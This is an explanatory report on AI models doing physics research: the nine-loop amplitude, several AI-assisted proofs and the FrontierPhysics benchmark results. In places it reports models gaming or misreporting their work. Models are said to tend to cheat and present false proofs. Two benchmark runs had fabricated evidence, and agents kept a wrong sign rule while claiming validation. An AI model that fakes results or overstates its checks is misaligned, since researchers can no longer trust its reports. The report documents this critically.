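Lance Dixon of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory and Yu-Ting Liu computed the amplitude to eight loops indirectly, using the first of the two form factors, which Dixon and other collaborators had already bootstrapped to eight loops. That form factor is easier to compute than the amplitude because it depends on two variables instead of three. Dixon and colleagues had also noticed that, after a change of variables, the words of the form factor are those of the amplitude spelled backwards. They call this antipodal duality, and nobody understands well why it holds.

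Reversing the words was a large computation, because the form factor has 6 terms at one loop, 12 at two and more than 1.67 billion at eight. The result gave the amplitude only on a two-dimensional surface within the three-dimensional space of its variables. Dixon and Liu had to extend it to the whole space, but nine independent functions vanish on that surface, so the duality could not determine how much of each to include. Symmetry reduced the nine unknown amounts to three, which Dixon and Liu fixed using the amplitude's known behaviour where all three variables go to zero. The result passed their tests in several other limits.

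Dixon's team went on to try for nine loops, without success.

### Von Hippel's challenge

Von Hippel left research and became a science writer. In August 2026 he published *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* on his blog, 4 gravitons. He had noticed that scholars tend to be sceptical about AI until it reaches their own subject. He thought scattering amplitudes might be special, and said he would start to worry when AI solved one of the field's big outstanding problems, as opposed to the student-level ones it had solved so far. His examples were whether N=8 supergravity, a theory of gravity, gives infinite answers at seven loops, and the six-gluon amplitude at nine loops. The solution also had to fit a computing budget that an ordinary academic could afford.

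He later added that the idea came from a June conference in Dixon's honour. According to 4 gravitons, the physicist Anastasia Volovich called the nine-loop calculation "a benchmark" for measuring any AI takeover at that conference.

In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains why he wanted a computation rather than a proof. Progress in mathematics depends on new ideas, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. Computation "felt more solid" to him. Physicists knew in principle how to get to nine loops, and he had worked on similar calculations. He expected the calculation to need either a lot of computer power or a new technique that made so much power unnecessary.

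### What Claude did

Two physicists at Anthropic took up the challenge using Claude Science, the company's system for researchers, and told von Hippel at the end of August that they had met it. The fullest account of the run, apart from von Hippel's, is *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. The prompt asked for the six-particle amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills at nine loops. One of the physicists then told Claude that it was bedtime, and that it should report every four to six hours and keep going unless told to stop. According to 张's *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (2026), the only other input was requests for progress reports.

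Claude computed the amplitude in two ways. The first was a direct bootstrap of the six-gluon functions, which it programmed in Python with SymPy.

For the second, Claude followed Dixon and Liu's indirect route and bootstrapped the form factor to nine loops. The established method would have needed 1.85 million unknowns, and the equations did not fit in the computer's memory, so Claude used the duality to work out part of the answer in advance. Because the duality works in both directions, Claude could presumably infer a good deal about the endings of the form factor's words from what physicists know about the beginnings of the amplitude's. This advance work, together with symmetry, cut the unknowns to 76,000, and the physical conditions left exactly one solution. Claude solved the equations in whole numbers, as Dixon and Li had, so it could repeat the calculation with a different prime as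 a check. Translated back into the amplitude, the result has more than 30 billion terms on the two-dimensional surface alone, about 18 times as many as at eight loops.

The two methods agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. (There are far fewer than 30 billion, probably because physicists store these results in a nested form, in which each function refers to simpler ones.) A programming mistake in one calculation would be very unlikely to reproduce the other's numbers. The agreement is also evidence that the duality still holds at nine loops, provided the direct calculation did not rely on it. But Claude wrote both programs, and both use the same kind of alphabet and similar conditions on which letters can appear where. If one of those shared assumptions failed for the first time at nine loops, both results could be wrong in the same way.

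Each method cost between $1,000 and $2,000 at ordinary prices, mostly for running Claude. The Python programs for the direct bootstrap cost about $100, the price of 96 processors for a week. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), a follow-up on the blog 4 gravitons, von Hippel finds it crazy that at least 90 percent of the computing cost went on the language model. He adds that he has applied for grants with larger travel budgets.

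### Dixon's check and a second nine-loop result

Anthropic sent the result to Dixon on September 1, the day it released Fable 5.1. He spent two weeks checking it and found it correct. The files are public, so other specialists can test them too.

According to 新智元, Dixon commented on von Hippel's article that most of the theorists he knows had accepted that language models would change physics sooner or later, but didn't know when it would happen to them. For him it happened on September 1. He was not heartbroken, for two reasons. First, his group was already training its own small models to predict amplitudes at higher loops, because it could verify any answer a machine proposed. He said Claude is the same type of neural network, only about a million times larger. Second, Claude had used methods that he and his collaborators had developed. It also delivered the answer in their file format,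 which he took as a courtesy. He remarked that while he was checking Claude's result, Claude was also checking all of their earlier work. He thinks Claude may understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except the people who wrote them.

His colleague Kyle Cranmer was less relaxed. He wrote on X that he was still processing the news that Anthropic had scooped their group, and that he wished the group had had the time and resources to do it first.

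Anthropic was scooped twice. Claude had finished by the end of August, but on September 17, eight days before Anthropic's announcement, Song He of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues published the core data of the same amplitude for two to nine loops. OpenAI's GPT-6 helped them with some of the conditions, but they designed the calculation themselves. Von Hippel describes their data as most of the result, obtained with much less AI assistance than Anthropic used.

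The second result makes it less impressive that the nine-loop calculation was possible. The calculation evidently did not need enormous computing power. A small group of experts could do it at about the same time, although only Claude did it with so little supervision.

### How far to trust the account

Anthropic published the story on its own website and paid von Hippel for his time. On his blog, 4 gravitons, he writes that the fee was about the middle of the range he earns from journalism, that the company could only propose light edits, and that he signed nothing, not even a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic asked him to clarify some points and add scientific detail, but he says he did not change his message.

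But he has not seen the logs of the run, and he did not start out sceptical. He believes the account because the Anthropic physicists could look up details whenever he asked, and because the result fits what he would expect of such a system. He adds that they did not use an internal model, so other scientists would soon find out if they had exaggerated. Claude did the work shortly before Fable 5.1 became public, but that does not affect whether others can repeat it.

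Dixon also had a stake in the result, which extends his research programme and supports his earlier papers. But his own group was working towards the same goal, so he had no obvious reason to be lenient with a competitor. He is also one of the few people with the tools to do the check.

The evidence for the amplitude is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how Claude produced it. Dixon's tests and the agreement between the two methods would be just as convincing even if the Anthropic physicists had helped more than they reported. Anthropic is the only source for the claims that Claude received a single prompt and worked without supervision. It is also unknown how many other problems Anthropic tried, or whether an earlier run failed. If there were many failures, the cost of the successful run would understate the total cost.

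Von Hippel's one complaint was that Anthropic contacted Dixon only after solving the problem. Von Hippel felt "more than a little blindsided" because AI companies had usually spoken to an academic before attempting a problem, as OpenAI did before its gluon amplitude result in March, and he expected the same this time. He has asked Anthropic to speak to the scientists involved before it tries any of the other problems he listed.

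### What Claude inherited and what it added

Nearly all the physics came from people. Dixon and others had found the alphabet, the forbidden pairs of letters, the behaviour in the parallel limit and the duality, and they had explained the procedure over several papers. Von Hippel calls the procedure "a clear recipe", though not an easy one. He had expected nine loops to require a new technique, but concluded that they did not.

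This may be slightly unfair to Claude. Using the duality to fill in part of the form factor made it possible to fit a calculation into memory that would otherwise have been too large. All the ingredients were in the literature, but someone had to see that they could be used this way. This is a much smaller contribution than discovering the duality, but an expert who had done the same would probably describe it in a paper as an improvement to the method.

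Claude's larger contribution was programming and persistence. It wrote the code from scratch, worked around a practical obstacle and kept the calculation consistent for days. Von Hippel was mostly unsurprised because he had followed scientists' work with such systems, but he doubts that Anthropic could have done the calculation six months earlier. He contrasts its cost with the $15 million that OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He thinks the nine-loop result shows little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do.

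Dixon makes a similar distinction. He considers it a great success that a language model can carry out a complicated recipe and organise the calculation, but thinks the more profound moment will come when a model proposes new physical principles before people do.

The bootstrap also suits an unattended agent unusually well, because mistakes are easy to notice. Dixon compares the calculation to a house of cards, in which one wrong sign brings everything down. That would be a problem for a model that could not repair its mistakes, but an agent that keeps trying can find the mistake and correct it without a physicist to tell it that something is wrong. Repeated attempts would have helped much less in a derivation like Schwartz's, where a wrong formula still gave a smooth and plausible curve.

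## What have physicists and models derived together?

The nine-loop calculation followed a procedure that physicists had already published. Finding a new formula, or proving one that people only suspect, is different because nobody knows beforehand which steps will lead to the answer. In 2026, physicists and OpenAI reported doing both.

### Gluon amplitudes that should have been zero

A gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether its spin points along its motion or against it. In the simplest approximation, which has no loops, physicists usually took the scattering amplitude to be zero if one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, showed that the amplitude is not always zero.

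The usual argument that the amplitude is zero works by counting. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, which describes the direction of its field. The amplitude is a plain number, so every polarisation vector must appear in a dot product with another one or with a momentum. Physicists can choose part of each polarisation vector freely, and one choice makes all the products of two polarisation vectors zero. Every polarisation vector must then be multiplied by a momentum, but the diagrams supply at most n − 2 momenta, so every term vanishes.

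The loophole is in that choice, which puts ⟨1a⟩ in the denominator of the polarisation vector of each plus gluon a, where gluon 1 is the one with minus helicity. For two gluons i and j, the square of their total momentum is a product of two brackets, ⟨ij⟩[ij]. In ordinary space-time the two brackets have the same size, so ⟨ij⟩ can vanish only if [ij] does. But the brackets are independent if the momenta are complex, or in Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space. If all the ⟨ij⟩ are zero and the [ij] are not, the usual choice divides by zero and the argument fails.

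Physicists already knew that the amplitude for three gluons is nonzero under these conditions. Guevara and colleagues found that it can also be nonzero for more than three gluons. No collider could measure such amplitudes directly, but they may resolve a puzzle about self-dual Yang-Mills theory, a simplified version of the full theory. Its classical equations have complicated solutions, and its amplitudes without loops should contain the same information, yet physicists thought nearly all of those amplitudes were zero.

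### From 32 terms to four factors

Under these conditions, two numbers describe each gluon: ω, which acts like an energy, and y, which acts like a direction. The remaining bracket is [ij] = ωᵢωⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ). After Guevara and colleagues divide out some common factors, the amplitude depends only on the signs of such brackets. The sign of [12], written s(1,2), is +1 or −1. A group of gluons has an ω equal to the sum of its members' ω's and a y equal to the average of their y's, weighted by ω. The sign for gluon 1 and the group of gluons 2 and 3 is then s(1,23).

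A recursion relation, equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams, gives the amplitudes one after another. The first two are

A₃ = s(1,2)

A₄ = ½[s(2,3)s(4,1) + s(1,2)s(3,4)]

The formula for five gluons has 8 terms and the one for six has 32, but the formulas become much simpler if gluon 1 is incoming and the others are outgoing, so that ω₁ is negative and the other ω's are positive.

| Gluons | Terms in the general formula | Amplitude if only gluon 1 comes in |
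|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | ½[s(1,2) + s(2,3)] |
| 4 | 2 | ¼[s(1,2) + s(2,3)][s(3,4) + s(4,1)] |
| 5 | 8 | ⅛[s(1,2) + s(2,3)][s(3,4) + s(1,23)][s(4,5) + s(5,1)] |
| 6 | 32 | (1/16)[s(1,2) + s(2,3)][s(3,4) + s(1,23)][s(4,5) + s(1,234)][s(5,6) + s(6,1)] |

The four-gluon case shows why this works. The product in the table equals the general formula if s(1,2) = s(2,3) or s(3,4) = s(4,1). Momentum conservation makes y₁ a weighted average of y₂, y₃ and y₄. If both equalities failed, y₂, y₃ and y₄ would all lie on the same side of y₁, which is impossible for an average.

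For example, suppose the three outgoing gluons have equal ω, with y₂ = 4, y₃ = 0 and y₄ = −1, so that y₁ = 1. All four signs are +1, and both formulas give an amplitude of 1. Swapping y₃ and y₄ changes only s(3,4), which becomes −1, and both formulas give zero.

The table suggests a formula for any number of gluons:

Aₙ = (1/2ⁿ⁻²) × the product of [s(m,m+1) + s(1,2…m)] for m = 2 to n − 1

Momentum conservation turns s(1,2…n−1) in the last factor into s(n,1), the form used in the table. Each factor is 2, 0 or −2, so the amplitude is always 1, 0 or −1.

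OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro first conjectured this formula. A specialist with the table could probably have guessed it too. Getting from 32 terms to the last row of the table is much harder, and Guevara and colleagues do not say who did that.

### How the proof works

A different, unreleased OpenAI model proved the formula. The proof starts from the recursion, which divides the outgoing gluons into consecutive groups in every possible way and adds up the contributions.

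A group of several gluons contributes through a quantity V, which contains one condition for each place where the list can be cut in two. If the gluon just left of the cut has a larger y than the gluon just right of it, the average y of all the gluons on the left must be smaller than the average on the right, and vice versa. If the condition fails at any cut, V is zero.

For outgoing gluons, it always fails at one cut or more. With two gluons this is obvious, because the averages are the y's of the two gluons. For a longer list, multiplying the two differences at each cut by each other and by the total ω on each side, then adding the results over all cuts, gives the total ω of the list times Σω(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average over the whole list. This sum is positive unless all the y's are equal, so the two differences must have the same sign at one cut or more.

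All the groups with more than one gluon therefore drop out, leaving only the term with every gluon on its own. This term has the opposite condition at each cut. Each cut contributes a factor of s(m,m+1) if that sign agrees with s(1,2…m), and zero otherwise. Both cases equal ½[s(m,m+1) + s(1,2…m)], and multiplying these factors together gives the formula.

The physicists used the recursion to check the solution by hand and tested it against several known properties of gluon amplitudes. One of these is Weinberg's soft theorem, which predicts how an amplitude changes as a gluon's energy goes to zero. When that gluon is the last one, the amplitude should become the amplitude for n − 1 gluons times ½[s(n−1,n) + s(n,1)]. This multiplier equals the last factor of the formula divided by two.

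Two of the five people who signed the paper work for OpenAI, so the company had a stake in the result, but the proof is short enough for specialists to check. Guevara and colleagues note that physicists do not yet understand what role these amplitudes play in the full theory, and that an even simpler formula may exist.

### The same result for gravity

The group extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity, a month later. In Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, the sizes of the brackets matter as well as their signs. The four-graviton amplitude is

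M₄ = ½(|[12]| |[34]| + |[13]| |[24]| + |[14]| |[23]|)

Suppose that graviton 4 comes in and the others go out, with y₁ < y₂ < y₄ < y₃. The amplitude then reduces to ([21] + [31])[32]. If the outgoing gravitons have ω = 1 and y = 0, 1 and 5, then ω₄ is −3 and y₄ is 2, and both expressions give 24. For five gravitons, the general formula has 44 terms, and in the corresponding region it reduces to

([21] + [31] + [41])([32] + [42])[43]

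Guevara and colleagues gave two derivations of a similar product for any number of gravitons. One uses a recently discovered symmetry of gravity and some assumptions about where the amplitude is smooth, and the other uses a recursion like the one for gluons. They credit GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal OpenAI model with a significant role "at all stages", so the models' contribution cannot be separated from the physicists'.

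### An identity about jammed spheres

Spheres packed into a box in no regular order jam when the box becomes so full that none of them can move. In 2014, Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Zamponi and three colleagues worked out a theory of jamming in infinitely many dimensions, where an exact treatment is possible. Two numbers in the theory, a = 0.29213… and b = 0.70787…, add up to 1 as precisely as anyone could compute them. Physicists had known the formula a + b = 1 for twelve years but couldn't prove it directly.

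The sum matters because it links two theories. The exponent α describes the small gaps between spheres, and the exponent θ describes the weak forces between them. If a + b = 1, then α = 1/(2 + θ). Matthieu Wyart and his collaborators had derived this relation differently, by assuming that the packing is only just stable.

Parisi and Zamponi (2026) report in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* that Claude Opus 4.7 derived the proof almost by itself. They used 40 prompts. They first had Claude solve the equations numerically and reproduce the 2014 values, and asked for a proof only at the end. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* explains that the problem suited a model because the conjecture was clear and physicists already knew the numerical answer.

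The proof uses a function f(t) that falls from 1 to 0 and a positive function p(t), each of which satisfies a known differential equation. Claude multiplied the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrated it. After several terms cancel, what remains is

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

where c is a third exponent and

K = ∫ p f(1 − f) dt,  N = ∫ p f²(1 − f) dt,  D = ∫ p (f′)² dt

D = 2N was already known from the 2014 theory, so the left side is zero. If K is not zero, a + b must be 1. Proving that K is positive requires showing that f stays between 0 and 1. The proof does this by relating f to an equation that biologists use for a spreading population, whose solutions stay in that range if they start there.

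Parisi and Zamponi pointed out some inconsistencies in an early version of the proof, and Claude corrected them. The two physicists then checked the proof, removed obscure and unnecessary passages, and edited the rest. They had expected the explanation to be a deep relation between the two functions, and had never tried this simpler approach. Claude's main contribution was finding the function to multiply by, since the algebra takes only a page or so once that function is known.

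*Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017) had already given an independent analytic argument for the identity, based on how two approximate solutions join. It left open a proof from the equations that define the exponents, and Claude found one. The new proof also makes some assumptions, such as the existence of the full solution, for which physicists have good numerical evidence but no proof.

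### A direct proof for the Veneziano amplitude

Physicists already had an indirect proof of the next result, which concerns Gabriele Veneziano's 1968 formula for how two strings scatter. At certain energies, the strings can join into a single heavier string, which can have different amounts of spin. The formula gives a coefficient for each spin at each of these energies, and no coefficient can be negative because each is a sum of squares.

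The coefficients depend on the number of dimensions of space-time, D. At the first massive level, the formula gives (25x² − 1)/8, where x is the cosine of the scattering angle. The coefficient for spin zero is the average of this over all directions. Since space has D − 1 dimensions, the average of x² is 1/(D − 1), and the coefficient is

(26 − D) / (8(D − 1))

This coefficient is zero at D = 26 and negative above it, so the theory fails in more than 26 dimensions. But any of the infinitely many other coefficients might have been negative at D = 26.

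A theorem from the 1970s, proved by constructing the possible states of the string, implies that none of the amplitude's partial-wave coefficients are negative. Physicists also wanted a proof from the formula itself, but had one only for up to ten dimensions. *On Unitarity of the Hypergeometric Amplitude* (2024) reached partial results for 12 dimensions and concluded that its methods did not bring a proof for 26 any closer. For superstrings, where the limit is ten dimensions, Mansfield (2025) found a direct proof in *Positivity of the Veneziano Amplitude in Ten Dimensions*, well before GPT-5.6 Sol was available.

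Chen and Yin (2026), in *Exact All-Level Positivity of the Bosonic Veneziano Amplitude*, prove the 26-dimensional case. They write each coefficient as a positive number times the last term of a sequence. The sequence starts at 1, and each later term is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The weights are all positive until the last six steps, where some can be negative. Chen and Yin therefore substitute these sums into one another until only terms from before those six steps remain. The new weights depend on a single polynomial with 1,360 terms. Its coefficients are all positive integers and its variables are never negative, so the new weights are positive too.

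A Mathematica program checks the polynomial with exact arithmetic. Chen and Yin caution that the check proves the result but doesn't give a physical reason why the last six steps work.

The only mention of AI is a sentence in the acknowledgements, which states that GPT-5.6 Sol assisted with the work but doesn't specify which steps it helped with. The model may have found the sequence, which would be a new idea, or it may only have done the algebra for the polynomial, which is a long but routine calculation. This paper is therefore weak evidence about what models can do.

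### The existence of Yang-Mills theory

OpenAI's most ambitious claim concerns Yang-Mills theory without the extra symmetries of the version in the nine-loop calculation. Physicists use approximations and computer simulations to calculate with quantum Yang-Mills theory, and the results agree well with experiment. But nobody had proved that an exact theory, satisfying a precise set of axioms, exists behind the approximations.

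OpenAI announced a proof on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to 字母榜 (2026), in *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?*, an internal model first constructed pure Yang-Mills theory, which has no quarks, then the full theory of the strong force, and then a unified theory that describes the Standard Model at very small distances. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the proof is 1,147 pages long.

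The first part of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that pure Yang-Mills theory exists. The second is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI has not settled the second part, and Antipov (2026) stresses in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that the prize problem is still open.

OpenAI did not publish the proof at first. It gave the material to David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang-Mills theory, and Gross formed a committee of five physicists to check it. Many mathematicians were annoyed that they could not see it. The committee promised a release in early November, starting with the Lean version. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reported that part of the proof was still missing when the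 release came.

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 3, 2026) explained that the committee's main task was to check that the definitions and the theorem matched what physicists mean by Yang-Mills theory. Lean can't check this. For example, a theory whose particles never interact also satisfies the usual axioms, so a theorem that required only those axioms would prove very little.

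On November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem had initially been "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang-Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. On the same day, they released all the remaining material, which they had not yet assessed. The existence of pure Yang-Mills theory therefore has much better support than the larger claims about the strong force and the Standard Model.

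4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), von Hippel's post about the announcement, points out that physicists rarely need a rigorous definition because their approximations already work. An exact definition would help mainly in controversial cases, where a sceptic might blame the approximation. A proof that the theory exists also does not predict any new measurement. Few people had worked on the problem, partly because it seemed too difficult to build a career on and partly because it did not seem urgent.

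The result is still impressive as evidence about long derivations, because a model produced an argument far longer than the other proofs described here and a computer checked the central theorem. It is less clear how much of the argument was new, since the credits were incomplete and, when von Hippel wrote, OpenAI had given little more than a rough timeline of how it got the result.

### Successes without a count of failures

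These accounts describe problems that the models solved, but do not report how many problems the same people and models made no progress on. Four successes would take four or five attempts if models solved 90 percent of such problems, and about 400 if they solved 1 percent, but the four published results could look the same in either case. TheoPhysEval avoids this problem because its researchers fixed the set of questions and reported every failure.

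Two of the few reported failures show that the models needed experts. Claude's first proof about jamming had mistakes, and OpenAI's first Yang-Mills theorem was too weak. In both cases experts found the fault and could still use the model's work, but a reader who saw only the final result would not know they had been needed. Parisi and Zamponi published their full conversations with Claude, so others can see how much help it got. Zamponi told Physics World that this kind of transparency is essential. He also worries that models will flood journals with poor papers that reviewers do not have time to check.

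Some failures are also hard to recognise. According to 4 gravitons, a model working on a problem it can't solve is likely to cheat, so a failed attempt may end in something that looks like a proof. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 gives some idea of how often finished papers are wrong. About 45 percent of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. By mid-November, three of the others had been retracted over a sign error. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but more errors may turn up, because a few weeks is not long enough to read that many papers carefully.

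The choice of problem also made success more likely. Parisi and Zamponi knew what the answer had to be, Chen and Yin knew that their statement was true, and Guevara and colleagues could test any guess with a recursion. Physicists often work on questions where they neither know the answer in advance nor have a way to test it.

It would help if more people announced their problems in advance, as von Hippel did with the nine-loop amplitude. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, have at least put their unfinished attempt at the Yang-Mills problem online. Zamponi is now trying the same approach on another problem about spheres, in which each sphere stays where it first lands. Because he announced this before getting a result, a failure would be about as informative as a success.

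## Does skill at set calculations carry over to whole research projects?

Skill at set calculations has so far carried over only partly to whole research projects. The best agents solve nearly every calculation that a physicist has already defined, but they fail most projects in which they have to choose the calculation themselves. The main evidence is *FrontierPhysics*, a November 2026 benchmark of 56 tasks that 42 physicists created from their own research. Its results count every attempt, including the failures that reports of individual successes leave out.

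### From a one-page brief to a paper

Each contributor had spent at least two weeks on the original project. Together they reported more than 8,000 hours of research, an average of over 140 per task. An agent gets a brief that doesn't specify a method, like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project. It then has ten hours to produce numerical results and a scientific paper.

One task concerns a chain of strontium atoms. A laser can excite an atom to a Rydberg state, and an excited atom stops its neighbours from being excited too. As the laser's detuning (its offset from the atoms' natural frequency) changes, the chain switches from disorder to a pattern in which every other atom is excited. The agent has to find the detuning at which this happens. Its simulated laboratory device holds at most three atoms, so the agent must measure those, build a model from the measurements, simulate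 longer chains and extrapolate.

The extrapolation is easy to get slightly wrong. At the transition, the strength σ of the pattern in the middle of the chain falls as the number of atoms L grows. Physicists multiply σ by a factor that cancels this fall, plot the result for several lengths, and look for the detuning where the curves cross. Far from any ends, the factor is L^(1/8). In a chain with open ends, it is

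[sin(π/(L + 2))]^(−1/8)

As the number of atoms increases from 7 to 11, the first factor grows by 5.8 percent and the second by 4.6 percent. If an agent uses the first factor, its curves will still cross, but at the wrong detuning.

GPT-6 Astra failed this task in all three runs that physicists reviewed. It used more measurements than would be feasible in a real experiment, did not calibrate the device, and was wrong about how open ends affect short chains. The reviewers also criticized the task because one assumption was unclear and the grading checked for particular words in the paper's section headings.

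### The two-part pass rule

To pass, a run needs both correct numbers and a sound paper. A program compares the numerical results with hidden reference values, and the run must pass every test. A reviewing agent that runs GPT-5.6 Sol then reads the paper, the code and the record of the run, and applies a rubric written by the task's author. The run fails if it misses any of the rubric's "blockers", the items the author considers essential to the science.

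Runs that pass also get a quality score. Each of the other rubric items has a weight w from 1 to 10, and the reviewing agent gives it a mark s of 0, 1 or 2. The score is

100 × Σws / (2Σw)

In the strontium task, the model of the chain and the quality of the extrapolation each have weight 8, the synthesis of the literature has weight 5 and the choice of sources has weight 2. If these were the only items, a run with full marks on the first two, half marks on the third and none on the fourth would earn 18.5 of 23 points, or about 80 out of 100. A run that fails scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 26.0 over all its runs, so its passing runs must have averaged about 95, and few of them were borderline.

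The number of runs that pass depends somewhat on which agent reviews them. In a first round of 166 Opus 5.5 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37, while Opus 5.5 passed 44 when it reviewed the same runs. The two reviewers passed almost the same number of Astra's runs.

The rubrics may also be stricter than journal review. Contributors supplied their own papers or reports for 33 tasks. These scored 96 percent on average, but in three tasks the contributor's paper failed a blocker. *FrontierPhysics* reports no pass rate for physicists given the same brief and ten hours.

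### How the models scored

Each model attempted every task three times, for 168 runs in total. The table gives results at each model's highest effort setting.

| Model | Passed the numerical tests | Passed the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2% | 9.5% |
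| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.7% | 0.0% |

The scores are low but rising quickly. Astra passed more than three times as many runs as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about two months older. Anthropic's Opus models improved by a similar amount from one version to the next. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra is small enough to be due to chance.

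A high score on set calculations is a poor guide to how a model will do on these projects. Fable 5.1 computed the nine-loop amplitude but passed only about one in nine of its project runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of TheoPhysEval's 50 problems but passed none of its project runs.

Requiring a sound paper lowered pass rates substantially. Opus 5.5 got all the numbers right in 77 runs but failed a blocker in 31 of them. Gemini 4 Argon got the numbers right in 53 runs and passed only 14. Even judged on the numbers alone, the best model failed more than half of its runs.

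### What went wrong in Astra's runs

The task authors read the records of all 168 runs of Astra at its second-highest setting, and a team of physicists checked their reports. Of these runs, 143 had failed the original grading. The reviewers could give a run several labels, so the shares below overlap.

| Problem | Share of the 143 failed runs |
|---|---|
| Insufficiently rigorous reasoning | 48% |
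| Poor physical judgement | 34% |
| Missing or badly used literature | 27% |
| Instructions missed or misunderstood | 26% |

In a typical lapse in rigour, an agent wrote a method that worked on its own data but not in other cases. In one cosmology task, the agent had to measure a characteristic distance from a bump in the distribution of galaxies. Its program always returned a precise distance, even when the data had no bump.

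Poor judgement usually meant overlooking what mattered most. In a task on ion traps, Astra solved the electrostatics correctly but did not connect the trap's depth to the loss of ions in an experiment. In another, on sources of error in an experiment with Rydberg atoms, it left out the decay of the Rydberg state, which a specialist would consider at once.

Plain physics mistakes were less common, affecting 26 of the 168 runs by a count of the final labels. The reviewers found fabricated evidence in only two runs.

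Nine runs failed only because of faulty tasks or grading. Correcting these results raises the pass rate from 14.9 to 20.2 percent, a much smaller correction than most in the Yale audit. *FrontierPhysics* then repaired the tasks and repeated or regraded the affected runs, which gave 19.6 percent. Authors may be reluctant to blame their own tasks, so the number of wrongful failures could be somewhat higher.

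### A check that shares the mistake

In circular self-verification, an agent tests its result with a method that relies on the same assumption as the result, so the test passes whether or not the assumption is true. This happened in all three runs of a task about quantum circuits that learn from data. Astra used a different circuit from the one the task required, then reused its own assumptions when checking its work.

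A circuit with a single qubit, much simpler than the real task, is enough to show the problem. Suppose the task specifies a rotation by an angle θ₁ about the y axis, then a rotation by θ₂ about the x axis. The output z is the average result of a measurement along the z axis, and it starts at 1. After both rotations,

z = cos θ₁ cos θ₂

The agent has to predict how fast the circuit learns when training adjusts the two angles. The speed is proportional to a quantity called the neural tangent kernel, K, which is the sum of the squared derivatives of z with respect to the angles:

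K = sin²θ₁ cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₁ sin²θ₂

If both angles are 45 degrees, K is 1/2. If the agent assumes both rotations are about the y axis, the angles add, so z = cos(θ₁ + θ₂) and K = 2 sin²(θ₁ + θ₂). At the same angles, K is then 2, and the agent predicts that learning is four times as fast as it actually is.

To check this, the agent changes each angle slightly in a simulation and measures how z responds. The answer is again 2, at any precision, because the simulation also has two rotations about the y axis. The check confirms that the agent differentiated correctly, but it cannot reveal that the circuit is wrong.

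Checking a limit can also miss the mistake. If θ₂ is zero, both circuits give z = cos θ₁. The agent needs a test value that comes from the task's description instead of its own program. With both angles at 90 degrees, the specified circuit gives z = 0 and the agent's circuit gives z = −1.

Astra made a related mistake in a task about how kinked polymers scatter radiation. In all three runs, it kept an incorrect sign rule, adjusted other parameters around it and claimed to have validated the result. Claude did much the same in Schwartz's project. Astra at least recorded the unresolved problem in an appendix, where a careful reader could have found it.

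Circular checks are also common in scientific programming. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* found that in 28.5 percent of 249 failed runs, the agent's tests contained the same error as its program. Using separate agents for programming and testing seemed to help. The estimated chance of solving a task three times in a row was 88.8 percent with separate agents, and no more than 78.8 percent for any agent that did both jobs. This was an exploratory trial on 17 tasks, but it supports the idea that a tester should work from the specification without relying on the programmer's reading of it.

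### How much of this is theory

The pass rates cover more than derivation. About 41 percent of the tasks involve a derivation, 61 percent involve simulation and 71 percent involve data analysis, and many involve more than one of these. Some tasks are about designing lasers, traps or sensors. The benchmark sorts its tasks by field, and most fields mix theory with experiment, so there is no separate pass rate for theory.

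The reviewers' notes still give some idea of how Astra did on theoretical work. These are examples, not a complete list.

| Task | Runs passed | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding a logic puzzle in a quantum magnet | 3 of 3 | Formulas correct, some weaknesses in the papers |
| Detecting entanglement with X-ray scattering | 2 of 3 | Physics correct, but important assumptions missing from the papers |
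| Simplified model of a layered (moiré) material | 1 of 3 | Numbers correct, but mostly by a special symmetry argument instead of a general method |
| Security of a quantum encryption scheme | 0 of 3 | Numbers correct, but security implications and key earlier work missing |
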